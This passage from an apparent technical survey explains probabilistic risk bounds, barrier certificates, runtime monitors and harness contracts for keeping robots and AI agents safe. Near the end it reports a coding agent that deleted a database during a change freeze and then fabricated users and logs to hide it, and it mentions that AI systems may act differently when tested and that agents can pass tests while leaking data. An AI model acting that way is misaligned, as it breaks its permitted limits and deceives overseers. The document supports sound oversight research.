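The drawback is that the agent sometimes does things that look reckless at the time. A supervisor who sees only the robot and the crates can't tell whether the robot is taking an authorised risk or malfunctioning. Anyone standing beside the crates faces a 90% risk of an accident, however rarely the situation arises. The plan also depends heavily on the estimate of how often crates block the way. If they do so in 20% of runs instead of 10%, the total risk is 18% instead of 9%.

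Another solution is to use a *time-consistent* risk measure. If plan A will be no riskier than plan B in every situation that can follow, such a measure never ranks A as riskier at the start. Some common measures are not time-consistent. Lindemann and colleagues note that controller designers often use the average loss in the worst part of the distribution, partly because it is convex. Here are two plans whose losses in euros depend on two tosses of a fair coin.

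| Plan | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the measure is the average of the worst half of the outcomes. At the start, this is 10 for plan A and (11 + 1)/2 = 6 for plan B, so B looks safer. If the first toss is heads, the measure becomes 10 for A and 11 for B. If it is tails, the measure becomes 0 for A and 1 for B. In either case, the agent will now rate A as safer than the plan it chose.

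A planner can make a measure consistent by applying it one step at a time, working backwards as in the recursion for the robot's collision risk. The planner first rates each situation after the first toss, then applies the same measure to those ratings. Plan A now gets 10 and plan B gets 11, so the ranking at the start agrees with the later rankings.

Applying a risk measure step by step makes caution build up. If an agent loses €1 for each head in ten tosses of a fair coin, the average loss in the worst half of runs is about €6.20. Applying the same measure at each toss gives €10, the loss when all ten tosses come up heads, which happens once in 1,024 runs. The result also isn't a failure probability, so a certifier can't read it as "at most one run in a hundred fails".

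Time consistency in this sense concerns rankings, so it doesn't guarantee that a plan will stay within a numerical limit later. The failure probability ranks plans consistently because the risk at the start is a weighted average of the later risks, yet the plan with the crates breaks the 10% limit once the crates appear. If a failure counts as a loss of 1, that plan's rating under the step-by-step measure is 0.2 at the start and 1 once the crates appear, so a planner with a limit of 0.1 would reject it at the start. But if crates blocked the way in only 4% of runs, the rating at the start would be 0.08, and the planner would accept the plan even though it would break the limit as soon as the crates appeared.

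To rule this out completely, the designer has to impose the limit in every situation a run can reach without failing. The robot would then take the long route, which is 15 minutes slower on average than the plan with the gamble. In the original warehouse, even a robot that always slows down would break a 1% limit of this kind whenever somebody came near at the start of the shift.

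## Bounding the risk of a run before it starts

Before the robot moves, a planner with a risk budget must assess how likely each plan is to fail. It can calculate this probability exactly if its model of the robot and its surroundings is small enough. For larger systems, engineers usually prove an upper limit instead, because that is easier.

### Backward recursion

*Probabilistic model checking* computes how likely a model is to satisfy a temporal-logic formula, such as one that limits the risk within T steps. For a fixed horizon, it uses the same backward recursion that gave the warehouse robot's 0.98% risk per shift.

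Here is a smaller example with invented figures. A machine can be normal, degraded or unsafe. In each step, a normal machine becomes degraded with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays normal. A degraded machine becomes unsafe with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to normal. An unsafe machine stays unsafe. Let N(k) and D(k) be the probabilities that a normal and a degraded machine become unsafe within k steps. Both are 0 for k = 0, and after that

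N(k) = 0.99 · N(k − 1) + 0.01 · D(k − 1)

D(k) = 0.1 + 0.9 · N(k − 1).

| Steps left | Risk from normal | Risk from degraded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.00199 | 0.1009 |

A normal machine can't become unsafe in a single step, so checking one step ahead finds no risk. Over two steps the risk is 0.01 · 0.1 = 0.001, and over 1,000 steps it is about 63%.

Each round of the recursion uses every possible transition once. This model has four transitions out of its safe states, so a horizon of 1,000 steps takes about 4,000 multiplications, even though the machine can stay safe for 1,000 steps in more than 10²⁰⁰ ways. If the model leaves the choice of action open, each round can use the riskiest action in each state, which gives an upper limit on the risk under any policy. Using the safest action instead gives the lowest risk that any policy can achieve.

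The difficulty is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the system. A robot described by six quantities, each divided into 100 intervals, has 10¹² states. Rickard, Abate and Margellos cite this growth as a reason to look for methods that don't divide up the state space (*Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, 2025).

### Barrier functions

A *stochastic barrier function* is one such method. It is a function V that gives every state x a danger score and meets three conditions:

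- V(x) is at least 0 in every state.
- V(x) is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the score rises by at most c per step on average: E[V(next state) | x] ≤ V(x) + c, where c is a constant that isn't negative.

The probability that a run from x₀ becomes unsafe within T steps is then at most V(x₀) + cT.

The proof uses a *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is at most its present value. A gambler's money is a supermartingale if none of the bets favour the gambler. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that if a supermartingale starts at m and never goes below zero, its probability of ever reaching 1 is at most m. So a gambler who starts with 5 cents and can't borrow has at most a 5% chance of ever holding a euro. To see why, suppose that many such gamblers play and each stops on reaching one euro. Their average holding can't rise above 5 cents.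 Each gambler who succeeds holds at least a euro, so at most one in twenty can succeed.

The danger score may rise by c per step, so it isn't a supermartingale itself. The remedy is to add an allowance for the steps that are left. Let

M(k) = V(xₖ) + c(T − k),

and keep V fixed once the run has become unsafe. In each step, V rises by at most c on average while the allowance falls by c, so M is a supermartingale. It never goes below zero, and it starts at V(x₀) + cT. If the run becomes unsafe within T steps, M is at least 1 at that moment, and Ville's inequality gives the bound. The control theorist Harold Kushner derived bounds of this type in the 1960s.

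For the machine, we can set V to 0 for normal, 0.1 for degraded and 1 for unsafe. From normal, the expected next score is 0.01 · 0.1 = 0.001. From degraded, it is 0.1, the same as the current score. All three conditions hold with c = 0.001, and the bound for a machine that starts normal is 0.001 · T.

| Steps | Exact risk | Barrier bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.199% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.89% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.4% | 10% |
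| 500 | 39% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 200% |

From 1,000 steps on, the bound is at least 100%, so it is uninformative. It adds the same 0.1% at every step, although fewer machines are left to fail. A better choice of V could tighten the bound a little, but this machine is certain to fail eventually, so no bound below 100% can hold for every horizon.

If the run can end safely, c can be zero. Suppose a normal machine finishes its job with probability 0.05 per step, becomes degraded with probability 0.01, and otherwise stays normal. Let V be 0 for finished, 0.02 for normal, 0.12 for degraded and 1 for unsafe. V never rises on average, so the risk is at most 2% however long the job takes.

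Barrier functions are most useful when the state is continuous. Suppose a robot follows a line on the floor. At each step its controller halves the robot's deviation x from the line, and a random disturbance then shifts x by an amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 cm. A deviation of a metre or more is unsafe. With x in metres, V(x) = x² is a valid score. Its expected next value is x²/4 + 0.0001, so it never rises by more than c = 0.0001 on average. If the robot starts on the line, its risk over 1,000 steps is at most 1,000c, or 10%. Over 10,000 steps the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the risk.

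With V(x) = x⁴ and normally distributed disturbances, c drops to 0.000000036, and the bound for 1,000 steps drops to 0.0036%. The robot hasn't changed, so most of the original 10% came from a poor choice of V. But the second bound depends on the shape of the normal distribution, while the first holds for any disturbance with the same mean and standard deviation, whatever happened before.

### Certificates from sampled runs

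Finding a good V usually takes expertise in the particular system. If V is a polynomial, convex optimisation can sometimes find it. Other methods train a neural network to serve as V, then use a solver to prove that it meets the conditions everywhere. These approaches need the system's equations of motion. Rickard and colleagues instead train the network on recorded runs and bound the probability that the conditions fail on a new run.

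In the basic setting, the starting state is random, but the system then moves deterministically. The score V must be at most 0 in every starting state and above 0 in every unsafe state. For a run of T steps, any rise in V at each step must be less than 1/T of the gap between the highest starting score and the lowest unsafe score, so the total rise can't close the gap. If starting states score at most −1 and unsafe states at least 1, V can rise by just under 0.002 per step over 1,000 steps, but only a tenth of that over 10,000 steps. Longer horizons are therefore harder to certify, as with the stochastic barrier.

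V can meet the step condition on every recorded run and still fail it on the next one. The bound for new runs relies on *compression*, meaning that a small part of the data would have produced the same V. Suppose the algorithm trains on 1,000 independent runs, and 5 of them alone would have led to the same V. The other 995 then serve as a test. A function V that fails on more than a fraction r of new runs would pass this test with probability below (1 − r)⁹⁹⁵. There are about 8 trillion ways to pick 5 runs out of 1,000, so we multiply this probability by 8 trillion (a union bound). We also need a correction because nobody knew beforehand that 5 runs would be enough. After both corrections, we can say with 99% confidence that V fails on at most 4.1% of new runs.

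This calculation uses an old and simple form of the argument, whereas Rickard and colleagues use more recent results from a field called the scenario approach. The main attraction of both is that the bound depends on how many runs the algorithm needed, so it doesn't automatically get worse as the number of state variables grows. Rickard and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one whose bounds grow exponentially with the dimension of the space the samples come from.

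Learning a certificate can be a roundabout way to bound the risk if that is the only aim. In the example, all 1,000 runs were safe, which alone shows with 99% confidence that the risk is at most 0.46%. The learned V gives a weaker bound, but it also shows which states are close to danger. Rickard and colleagues see this as a first step towards using such certificates to design controllers.

### Safety conditions for one step at a time

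A controller that has to react within milliseconds can't repeat a long calculation at every step. In *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2021) explain that methods that look far ahead are slow, while faster methods that limit only the risk of the next instant let small risks add up. Supermartingale bounds cover long horizons with little computation during the run, but they can make the controller needlessly cautious.

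Their solution is to compute the long-term risk beforehand and control how it changes during the run. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, develop the method further. Let F(x) be the probability that a system in state x stays safe for the next H units of time if it keeps using its ordinary controller. The target is to keep this probability at 1 − ε or above. At every moment, the system may take only actions that satisfy

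expected rate of change of F ≥ −α · (F(x) − (1 − ε)),

where α is a positive constant. With ε = 0.1 and α = 1, F may fall at an average rate of up to 0.05 per unit of time when it is 0.95. At 0.9 it may not fall, and at 0.85 it has to rise at a rate of at least 0.05.

If F starts above 1 − ε and the system always satisfies this condition, the average of F over all runs never drops below 1 − ε. Averaging both sides of the condition proves this, because it shows that the average of F can't decrease when it is at or below 1 − ε. The condition is "myopic" because checking it requires looking only at the next instant.

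Engineers must still do the long calculation, but they can do it before the run. They need F and its first and second derivatives, which determine how fast F changes, for every state the system might visit. In their simulations, Wang and colleagues estimated F from 10,000 sampled runs at a time. During the run, the controller only has to solve a linear inequality for its action. It can also correct a neural network without analysing the network's weights, since it needs only the current output.

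The method was tested on a simple system with one state variable, x. The system was safe as long as x was at least 1, and the target was a 90% chance of staying safe for the next 10 units of time. When the controller always took the riskiest action that the condition allowed, the average of F stayed near 0.9. Three existing methods that limited only the next instant let it drop well below 0.9, at least with the settings used in the comparison.

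In a second test, the controls stopped working whenever x fell to 1.5 or below, and the system then drifted into the unsafe region. The average of F stayed near 0.8, compared with 0 for the other methods. This is still below the target of 0.9, presumably because no action can satisfy the condition once the controls stop working.

The theorem has the same limitation when a failure is permanent. After a collision, F is 0 and no action can raise it, so the system can no longer satisfy the condition. If the system can return to safety, the guarantee applies separately to each window of length H, so it allows the system to leave the safe region in one window out of ten, as long as it comes back. If the windows are independent, a run of 100 will then almost certainly leave the safe region at least once. A designer who wants to limit the risk over the whole run has to make H as long as the run.

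Estimating F by simulation also becomes harder as the target gets stricter. If the acceptable risk is one in a million, 10,000 simulated runs will most likely contain no failures, so they can't show whether a state meets the target.

### Where the probabilities come from

All these bounds depend on assumptions about the environment. Backward recursion and barrier functions use transition probabilities. Wang and colleagues need the equations of motion and the size of the random disturbances. Rickard and colleagues don't need equations, but they assume that future runs come from the same source as the recorded ones. The main objection to such guarantees is that nobody can justify these assumptions for an AI system that acts in the open world.

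*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for relying on a model anyway. It proposes giving advanced AI systems a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the specification holds in the model. The proof may establish an upper limit on the probability of harm.

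They argue that testing also relies on strong assumptions. A driverless car's record of a million safe miles is no longer a reliable guide if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. They cite bridges as a precedent for using theory. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

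Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, later replied to critics in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann considers Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* one of the most substantive critiques. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world, and that the most worrying threats involve people, whom nobody can model precisely. For example, proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body, and even with a perfect simulator, nobody could measure the body in enough detail to start the simulation. Dickson concludes that we can hope at most for guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

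Part of the disagreement is about what is being guaranteed. Dickson thinks the proponents are promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can contain a probability of harm, so the approach doesn't require a zero failure rate. That correction is fair, but it doesn't answer the main objection, because a proof that the risk is at most 1% depends on the model just as much as a proof that it is zero.

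Dalrymple and colleagues answer the main objection partly by including the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is the product formula again, so ε must bound the probability of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. Over a long run, the guarantee is useful only if ε is tiny. Someone has to estimate ε from evidence about the world, because it can't be derived from the model itself.

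They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for accurate models to exist. This doesn't seem to follow, because a system can carry out a plan by watching the results and correcting its course, without predicting them far ahead. Even if the system has an accurate internal model, people may not be able to put it into a form they can check. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for every behaviour in the set.

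Ammann adds that the model doesn't have to be precise, as long as everything in it is true. If all it includes about a temperature is that it stays below 50 degrees, the exact temperature doesn't matter. For the DNA example, Ammann suggests checking every protein of a virus against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone, so there is no need to simulate a whole body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the wider plan for protection against dangerous viruses is beyond current capabilities.

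Steve Omohundro, another co-author, argued instead in a comment on Ammann's post that the proof only has to show that a DNA synthesis machine can't produce any sequence outside an approved list, which a biosafety board would draw up. This is much easier to prove, because it concerns the machine and not the human body. But the proof doesn't cover whether the approved sequences are harmless, which depends on the board's judgement.

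Ammann also proposes two safeguards against errors in the model. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a more cautious policy when they differ. The guarantee can also be limited to a short period, after which the system needs a new proof to continue. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee assumes that the model is right. One commenter, who had attended the workshop where the framework was drafted, overlooked this in objecting that monitoring would be pointless if one really believed in the guarantee.

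The same commenter made a stronger point by calling the approach "vaporware" and asking for a demonstration. Another asked how anyone could build a model of human psychology that is both true and informative enough to be useful. In the post, Ammann largely concedes that kind of case, and recommends the approach for fields with well-established science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Ammann doesn't consider it promising for chatbots.

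Later publications haven't settled the dispute. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal but notes that they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their models from experience while building a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error of such a simplification, but the combined system is still a proposal. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a model safe to use. Errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions, and they can persist when the model is updated.

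How far ahead a model is useful depends on how fast small errors grow. In *Certified World Models*, Hongbo Wang (2026) analyses this for learned models that build in the symmetries of the system they describe. The effect of small defects in the model stays bounded where the motion pulls nearby states together, grows in proportion to the number of steps where it neither pulls them together nor drives them apart, and grows exponentially where the motion is chaotic. If errors double at every step, making a model a thousand times more accurate extends the usable forecast by only about ten steps.

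## Checking a run while it happens

A bound established before the run relies on a model of what will happen, but once the robot is moving, a program can observe what actually happens. *Runtime verification* compares a run with a written requirement while the run is happening, and the program that does this is a *monitor*. A basic monitor needs no model of the robot or the warehouse, so it also works for systems too complex to analyse, such as agents built on large language models.

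### Building a monitor

Setting up runtime verification takes four steps.

1. Write the requirement as a formula. For example, "the robot stays out of the loading bay until it has clearance" is ¬bay U clear.
2. Translate the formula into an automaton, which software can do automatically.
3. Connect the automaton to the system so that it receives every event the formula mentions.
4. After each event, read the verdict from the automaton's current state.

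The last step is less simple than it sounds, because a temporal-logic formula is true or false of an infinite run and the monitor only has a prefix. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts:

- **True:** every continuation of the prefix satisfies the formula.
- **False:** no continuation satisfies it.
- **Undecided:** some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

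With only two verdicts, a robot still waiting outside the bay would count as having met or broken the requirement, and either verdict would be misleading.

The monitor for the loading-bay rule has one state for each verdict. It starts in "undecided". Clearance moves it to "true", and entering the bay without clearance moves it to "false". After that the verdict never changes, so monitoring can stop. Bauer and colleagues use a formula of the same form to check that a C++ program starts no threads before it has finished initialising.

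The general method starts with two automata, one that accepts the infinite runs satisfying the formula and one that accepts the runs violating it. Each can be in several states at once, because the run may continue in different ways. The method discards every state from which the automaton can't accept any continuation. If the violation automaton has no states left after some prefix, no continuation can violate the formula, so the verdict is "true". If the satisfaction automaton has none left, the verdict is "false". Otherwise it is "undecided". The last step combines the two automata into a single machine and reduces it to the smallest one that gives the same verdicts.

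In the worst case, the size of this machine grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but in practice it is usually small. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 54 formulas from a collection of real specifications, and the number of states was roughly in line with the length of the formula.

A monitor built this way reports a violation as soon as the prefix makes it unavoidable under the formula. Some other methods can miss a violation. For example, G (safe ∨ F false) means "always safe", because "false" can never come true. A method that has to settle each part of the formula before reporting a violation will never settle F false, so it will report nothing even after the robot has become unsafe.

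A monitor can also work without an automaton, by rewriting the formula after each event to state what the rest of the run must satisfy. In the loading-bay example, the formula stays the same while nothing happens, becomes "true" on clearance, and becomes "false" if the robot enters too early. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) prove in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* that this technique gives correct three-valued verdicts on finite prefixes, and a proof assistant checked their proofs.

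### Requirements that no monitor can settle

A formula is *monitorable* if, after every prefix, some further sequence of events would lead to the verdict "true" or "false". The loading-bay rule is monitorable because, as long as the verdict is undecided, clearance would make it true and entering the bay would make it false.

"The robot keeps returning to the charger", written G F charger, is not monitorable, because after any prefix the robot could go on visiting the charger forever or never visit it again. The monitor's only state is "undecided", so running it provides no information. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives the similar example of a drone that must reach and leave its destination infinitely often.

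Bauer and colleagues found that 43 of the 97 usable formulas in the collection had monitors that could only return "undecided". Because so many formulas have this problem, *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) proposes a "robust" semantics that makes more of them monitorable.

Monitors can also work for properties other than safety properties. "Parcel 17 eventually arrives" is a liveness property, and its monitor returns "true" when the parcel arrives, although it can never return "false". "Every parcel the robot picks up eventually arrives" is not monitorable if the robot can keep picking up parcels, because a later parcel might get lost. Bauer and colleagues also construct a monitorable formula that leaves some satisfying runs and some violating runs undecided forever.

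Adding a deadline usually solves the problem. If the robot has to return to the charger at least every 200 decisions, the monitor can report a violation once 200 decisions have passed without a visit.

### What a verdict guarantees

"False" means that this run has broken the requirement and "true" means that the run satisfies it, in both cases whatever happens next. Neither verdict gives a probability or applies to any other run. The monitor could return "true" for today's shift and "false" for tomorrow's with the same robot in the same building.

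An "undecided" verdict does not mean that the run has met the requirement. The monitor for "no collision" stays undecided throughout a collision-free run of unlimited length. If the requirement covers only a shift of 1,000 decisions, the verdict becomes "true" at the end of the shift, too late to help avoid a collision.

The verdict also depends on every continuation that can be written down, including those the system can't produce. In the braking example, a robot in state (0, 2) is certain to hit the wall at the next step. A monitor for d ≥ 0 still returns "undecided", because it has no model of the brakes and the formula alone allows d to stay at 0.

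A monitor can give a wrong verdict if it doesn't receive every event. For example, if a radio fault hides the clearance signal, the monitor will report a violation when the robot enters the bay, even though the robot had clearance. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds three verdicts for monitors that receive only some of the events: the requirement will remain undefined, it is unknown but will never appear violated to this monitor, and it is unknown but will never appear satisfied to this monitor.

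Detecting a violation doesn't prevent it. Bauer and colleagues define runtime verification as detection only, with no influence on what the program does. A monitor for collisions returns "false" after the robot has already hit somebody. Preventing a violation requires another component that blocks an action or switches to a backup controller, and the warning has to reach that component in time to act.

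### Predicting the rest of the run

A *predictive monitor* estimates the chance of a later violation while the verdict is still undecided. If an accurate Markov chain is available, as in the warehouse example, the monitor only needs to look up this probability. Engineers seldom have such a model, so most predictive monitors learn from recorded runs.

In separate work on monitoring, Lindemann and colleagues apply split conformal prediction to signal temporal logic. They again use the margin of a run, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula. For "stay at least a metre from people", the margin is the smallest distance during the run, minus a metre. The method works like this:

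1. Train a predictor that takes the prefix of a run and forecasts the rest.
2. Apply it to recorded runs that played no part in the training. For each one, subtract the actual margin from the predicted margin to see how far the forecast was too optimistic.
3. Treat these errors as the scores in split conformal prediction and find the threshold for a target of 95%.
4. In a new run, subtract the threshold from the predicted margin. The actual margin is at least this large with probability 95%.

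Suppose the threshold is 20 cm. If the monitor predicts a margin of 50 cm, the robot will have at least 30 cm to spare with 95% probability. If it predicts 15 cm, the lower limit is −5 cm, and the monitor can't rule out a violation at the 95% level. Another version puts a region around the forecast for each future moment and combines the regions with a union bound. This version is more cautious, but it shows when a violation might occur.

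The 95% is an average over all runs, including those for which the monitor raises an alarm. If the monitor clears only a fifth of the runs, up to a quarter of the cleared runs could end in a violation without breaking the guarantee, since a quarter of a fifth is 5%. The guarantee also covers only one forecast, made at a fixed point in the run. A monitor that makes a new forecast at every decision needs a stricter threshold, such as one based on the largest error in each calibration run.

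The main assumption is that new runs come from the same source as the calibration runs. Calibrating at a higher level can offset a small change in conditions. If no event's probability differs by more than 3 percentage points between the old and new conditions, a 95% guarantee falls to no less than 92%, and calibrating at 98% restores the 95%.

Over long runs, however, small changes add up. In the original warehouse, the probability that a shift has at most 14 encounters is about 92%. In the busy warehouse, where the chance of an encounter at each decision is 2% instead of 1%, it is about 11%. This difference of 81 percentage points makes the allowance useless. A predictor might still work well in the busy warehouse, but showing that would require new data.

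Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, suggests using monitors designed for changed conditions to supervise language models given unfamiliar prompts. The paper is a vision for future research and doesn't test such a monitor. It also suggests using language models to predict how a run will continue, with ordinary monitoring as a fallback when the predictions are unreliable. Ferrando notes that querying a language model may take too long for use in a car or a surgical robot.

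The conformal guarantee doesn't cover what the robot does after somebody acts on a warning, for example by slowing the robot down. Nobody intervened in the calibration runs, so the rest of that run no longer resembles them.

### ProbGuard

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a predictive monitor for agents, which learns a Markov chain. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The agent could break this rule through a series of individually harmless steps, such as turning on the stove and then going to fetch a parcel.

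First, an expert chooses a few yes-or-no statements about the situation, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". The answers make up an abstract state. ProbGuard then counts how often recorded runs move from one abstract state to another. In the example, the stove was off and the agent was in the kitchen 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, a probability of about 17%. ProbGuard also adds 1 to the count of each possible transition so that a rare event missing from the data doesn't get a probability of zero.

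During a run, ProbGuard looks up the probability that the agent, starting from its current abstract state, will stay safe. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard intervenes. It can stop the agent or add a warning to the agent's prompt that names the rule and the predicted risk. With θ = 0.9, a predicted 86% chance of staying safe triggers an intervention.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They used 30 recorded runs to learn the chain for each task.

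| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. In at least 87% of runs, the agent neither finished its task nor did anything unsafe. Warnings were a better compromise, lowering the unsafe share of runs by about 27 percentage points and the completed share by about 12. Stopping at the same threshold lowered these shares by 38 and 49 points, respectively.

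If the learned chain were exact and stopping were always safe, the threshold would also bound each run's risk at 1 − θ. The monitor would immediately stop any run that started with a risk above 1 − θ. Every other run would start with a risk of at most 1 − θ, and stopping it later could only reduce the risk. This argument doesn't work for warnings, because the agent can ignore them or react badly. With θ = 0.9, the monitor intervenes when the predicted risk exceeds 10%, but 14% of the runs with warnings were still unsafe. Stopping isn't always safe either, because an agent that halts outside the kitchen leaves the stove on.

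The second test used Apollo, an open-source driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and doesn't use a language model. ProbGuard always gave a warning before the collision or traffic violation that ended each of the seven simulated scenarios. The longest warning time was 38.66 seconds, at θ = 0.7, but the false-alarm rate on safe runs was 100% at that threshold and 75% at θ = 0.5. Only θ = 0.3 produced no false alarms, with average warning times of 0.01 to 15.84 seconds.

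In three of the seven scenarios, the warning at θ = 0.3 came less than a second before the violation. Each check takes about 0.1 seconds, and Wang, Poskitt and colleagues suggest checking only every 0.5 to 1 second to limit the load. A car would have little or no time to react in these cases.

REDriver warns when the car's margin gets too small. ProbGuard at θ = 0.3 warned earlier than REDriver's most sensitive setting in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. The comparison doesn't include false-alarm rates for REDriver, so it doesn't establish which is better at the same rate of false alarms.

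The learned chains also lack the statistical guarantee that the method can provide in principle. Estimating the risk to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would have required between 530 and about 100,000 runs for each household task. For driving, a weaker guarantee that treats unobserved transitions as impossible would have required between 185 and 1,016 runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used only 30 runs to find out whether the monitor was useful with a realistic amount of data.

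More runs wouldn't fix a poor choice of abstract states, as they acknowledge. In the stove example, the chain records only whether the time limit has passed. It therefore assigns the same risk to an agent that left the kitchen one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago, although the second has almost no time to get back. Their driving monitor avoids this by including a countdown in the state. For the stove, a countdown in minutes would split one abstract state into ten, and each would need enough data of its own.

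More states also slow the monitor down. Computing the risk from scratch took 430 milliseconds per decision in the household tests. ProbGuard avoids most of this delay by calculating the risk for every abstract state beforehand, which cut the time to 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest chains and under 50 milliseconds for chains with 32 states.

### AgentGuard

ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment and doesn't update it during a run. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning a model while the agent works. A logger turns the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls into transitions between states that the developer has defined. A second component updates a Markov decision process after each transition, and a model checker periodically recalculates the probabilities of interest. If one of them crosses a limit, the system can alert a person or respond automatically.

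The example is RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs. Its states include "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". AgentGuard could estimate the chance of a successful fix and the expected number of further steps, so that an operator can stop an agent that is repeating steps without making progress.

In a Markov decision process, the highest probability of success assumes that the agent makes the best possible choices. Stopping the run is reasonable if even this probability is low. The agent may still choose badly and fail when it is high, so a limit on harm should use the highest probability of failure instead.

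AgentGuard is a working prototype, but Koohestani reports no measurements of its accuracy, warning times or false alarms. Developers still have to define the states by hand, and repeatedly rechecking a large model may be slow. Because the monitor learns during deployment, its estimates are least reliable at the start, when it has recorded few transitions.

### Runtime contracts for agents

Monitors judge what an agent does, whatever model it runs on. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right unit of safety for agents is the run together with evidence that others can check, rather than the model. Training can make a model less likely to misbehave, but it can't guarantee that a particular action is safe or that the agent has done what it claims.

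Their "contract" has two parts, both enforced by the *harness*, the software that connects the model to its tools. The preventive part restricts what the agent can do, for example by isolating it from the network or requiring a person to approve certain commands. Under the evidential part, the harness does not accept a task as complete until the run contains specified evidence. For a bug fix, the evidence could be a record of the changed files, the command that started the tests, the test results, and an identifier linking the results to that version of the code.

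Evidence about a run is hard if a fixed procedure can check it without trusting the agent, and soft if it depends on that trust, as the agent's own explanation does. In 2023, a lawyer in New York submitted a brief with six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Asking the model whether the cases were real produced only soft evidence, whereas looking them up in a legal database would have produced hard evidence.

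The rule that a bug fix can't be submitted until the tests have passed has the same form as the loading-bay rule, so a monitor can decide it from a finite prefix of the run. Some requirements can't be checked from the final answer alone. Liu, Guo and colleagues point out in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* that an agent can give a correct and harmless answer after reading files it had no permission to open. Solozobov (2026) adds in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* that evaluations with identical results can rest on very different evidence about what happened during the runs.

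Ng and colleagues make the record hard to alter by giving each event a hash computed from its content and the previous event's hash. Changing an old event then changes every later hash. This only helps if somebody keeps a trusted copy of the latest hash, because otherwise a person who controls the whole record could recalculate all the hashes. The hashes also can't show that the harness recorded every event.

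Ng and colleagues support their position with a survey of 52 incidents involving AI agents and language models. They judged that a working harness could have fully prevented 40 and partly mitigated 11. In a separate audit of 12 agent systems, 11 recorded tool output, but only two, GitHub's coding agent and a benchmark, had a documented check of evidence before accepting a task as complete.

The survey is weak evidence for how well harnesses work. Ng and colleagues classified the incidents themselves from public reports, when it was already clear which rule would have helped. A survey of failures also can't show how often the same rules would have blocked legitimate work. Ng and colleagues present the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as proof of what would have happened in each case.

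Genuine evidence can also fail to reveal a problem. Ng and colleagues cite research on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in which 7.8% of apparently correct fixes failed when researchers ran more of the developers' tests. A change can even fix the bug, send a password to somebody else and still pass every test, if none of them checks for the leak. Ng and colleagues' claim that an agent couldn't produce valid test results for a change that steals data therefore seems too strong.

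Checking the evidence at the end of a run may also be too late to prevent harm. In 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a database while changes were forbidden, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. An evidence check could have exposed the false report, but only an approval step before the deletion could have saved the data, as Ng and colleagues acknowledge.

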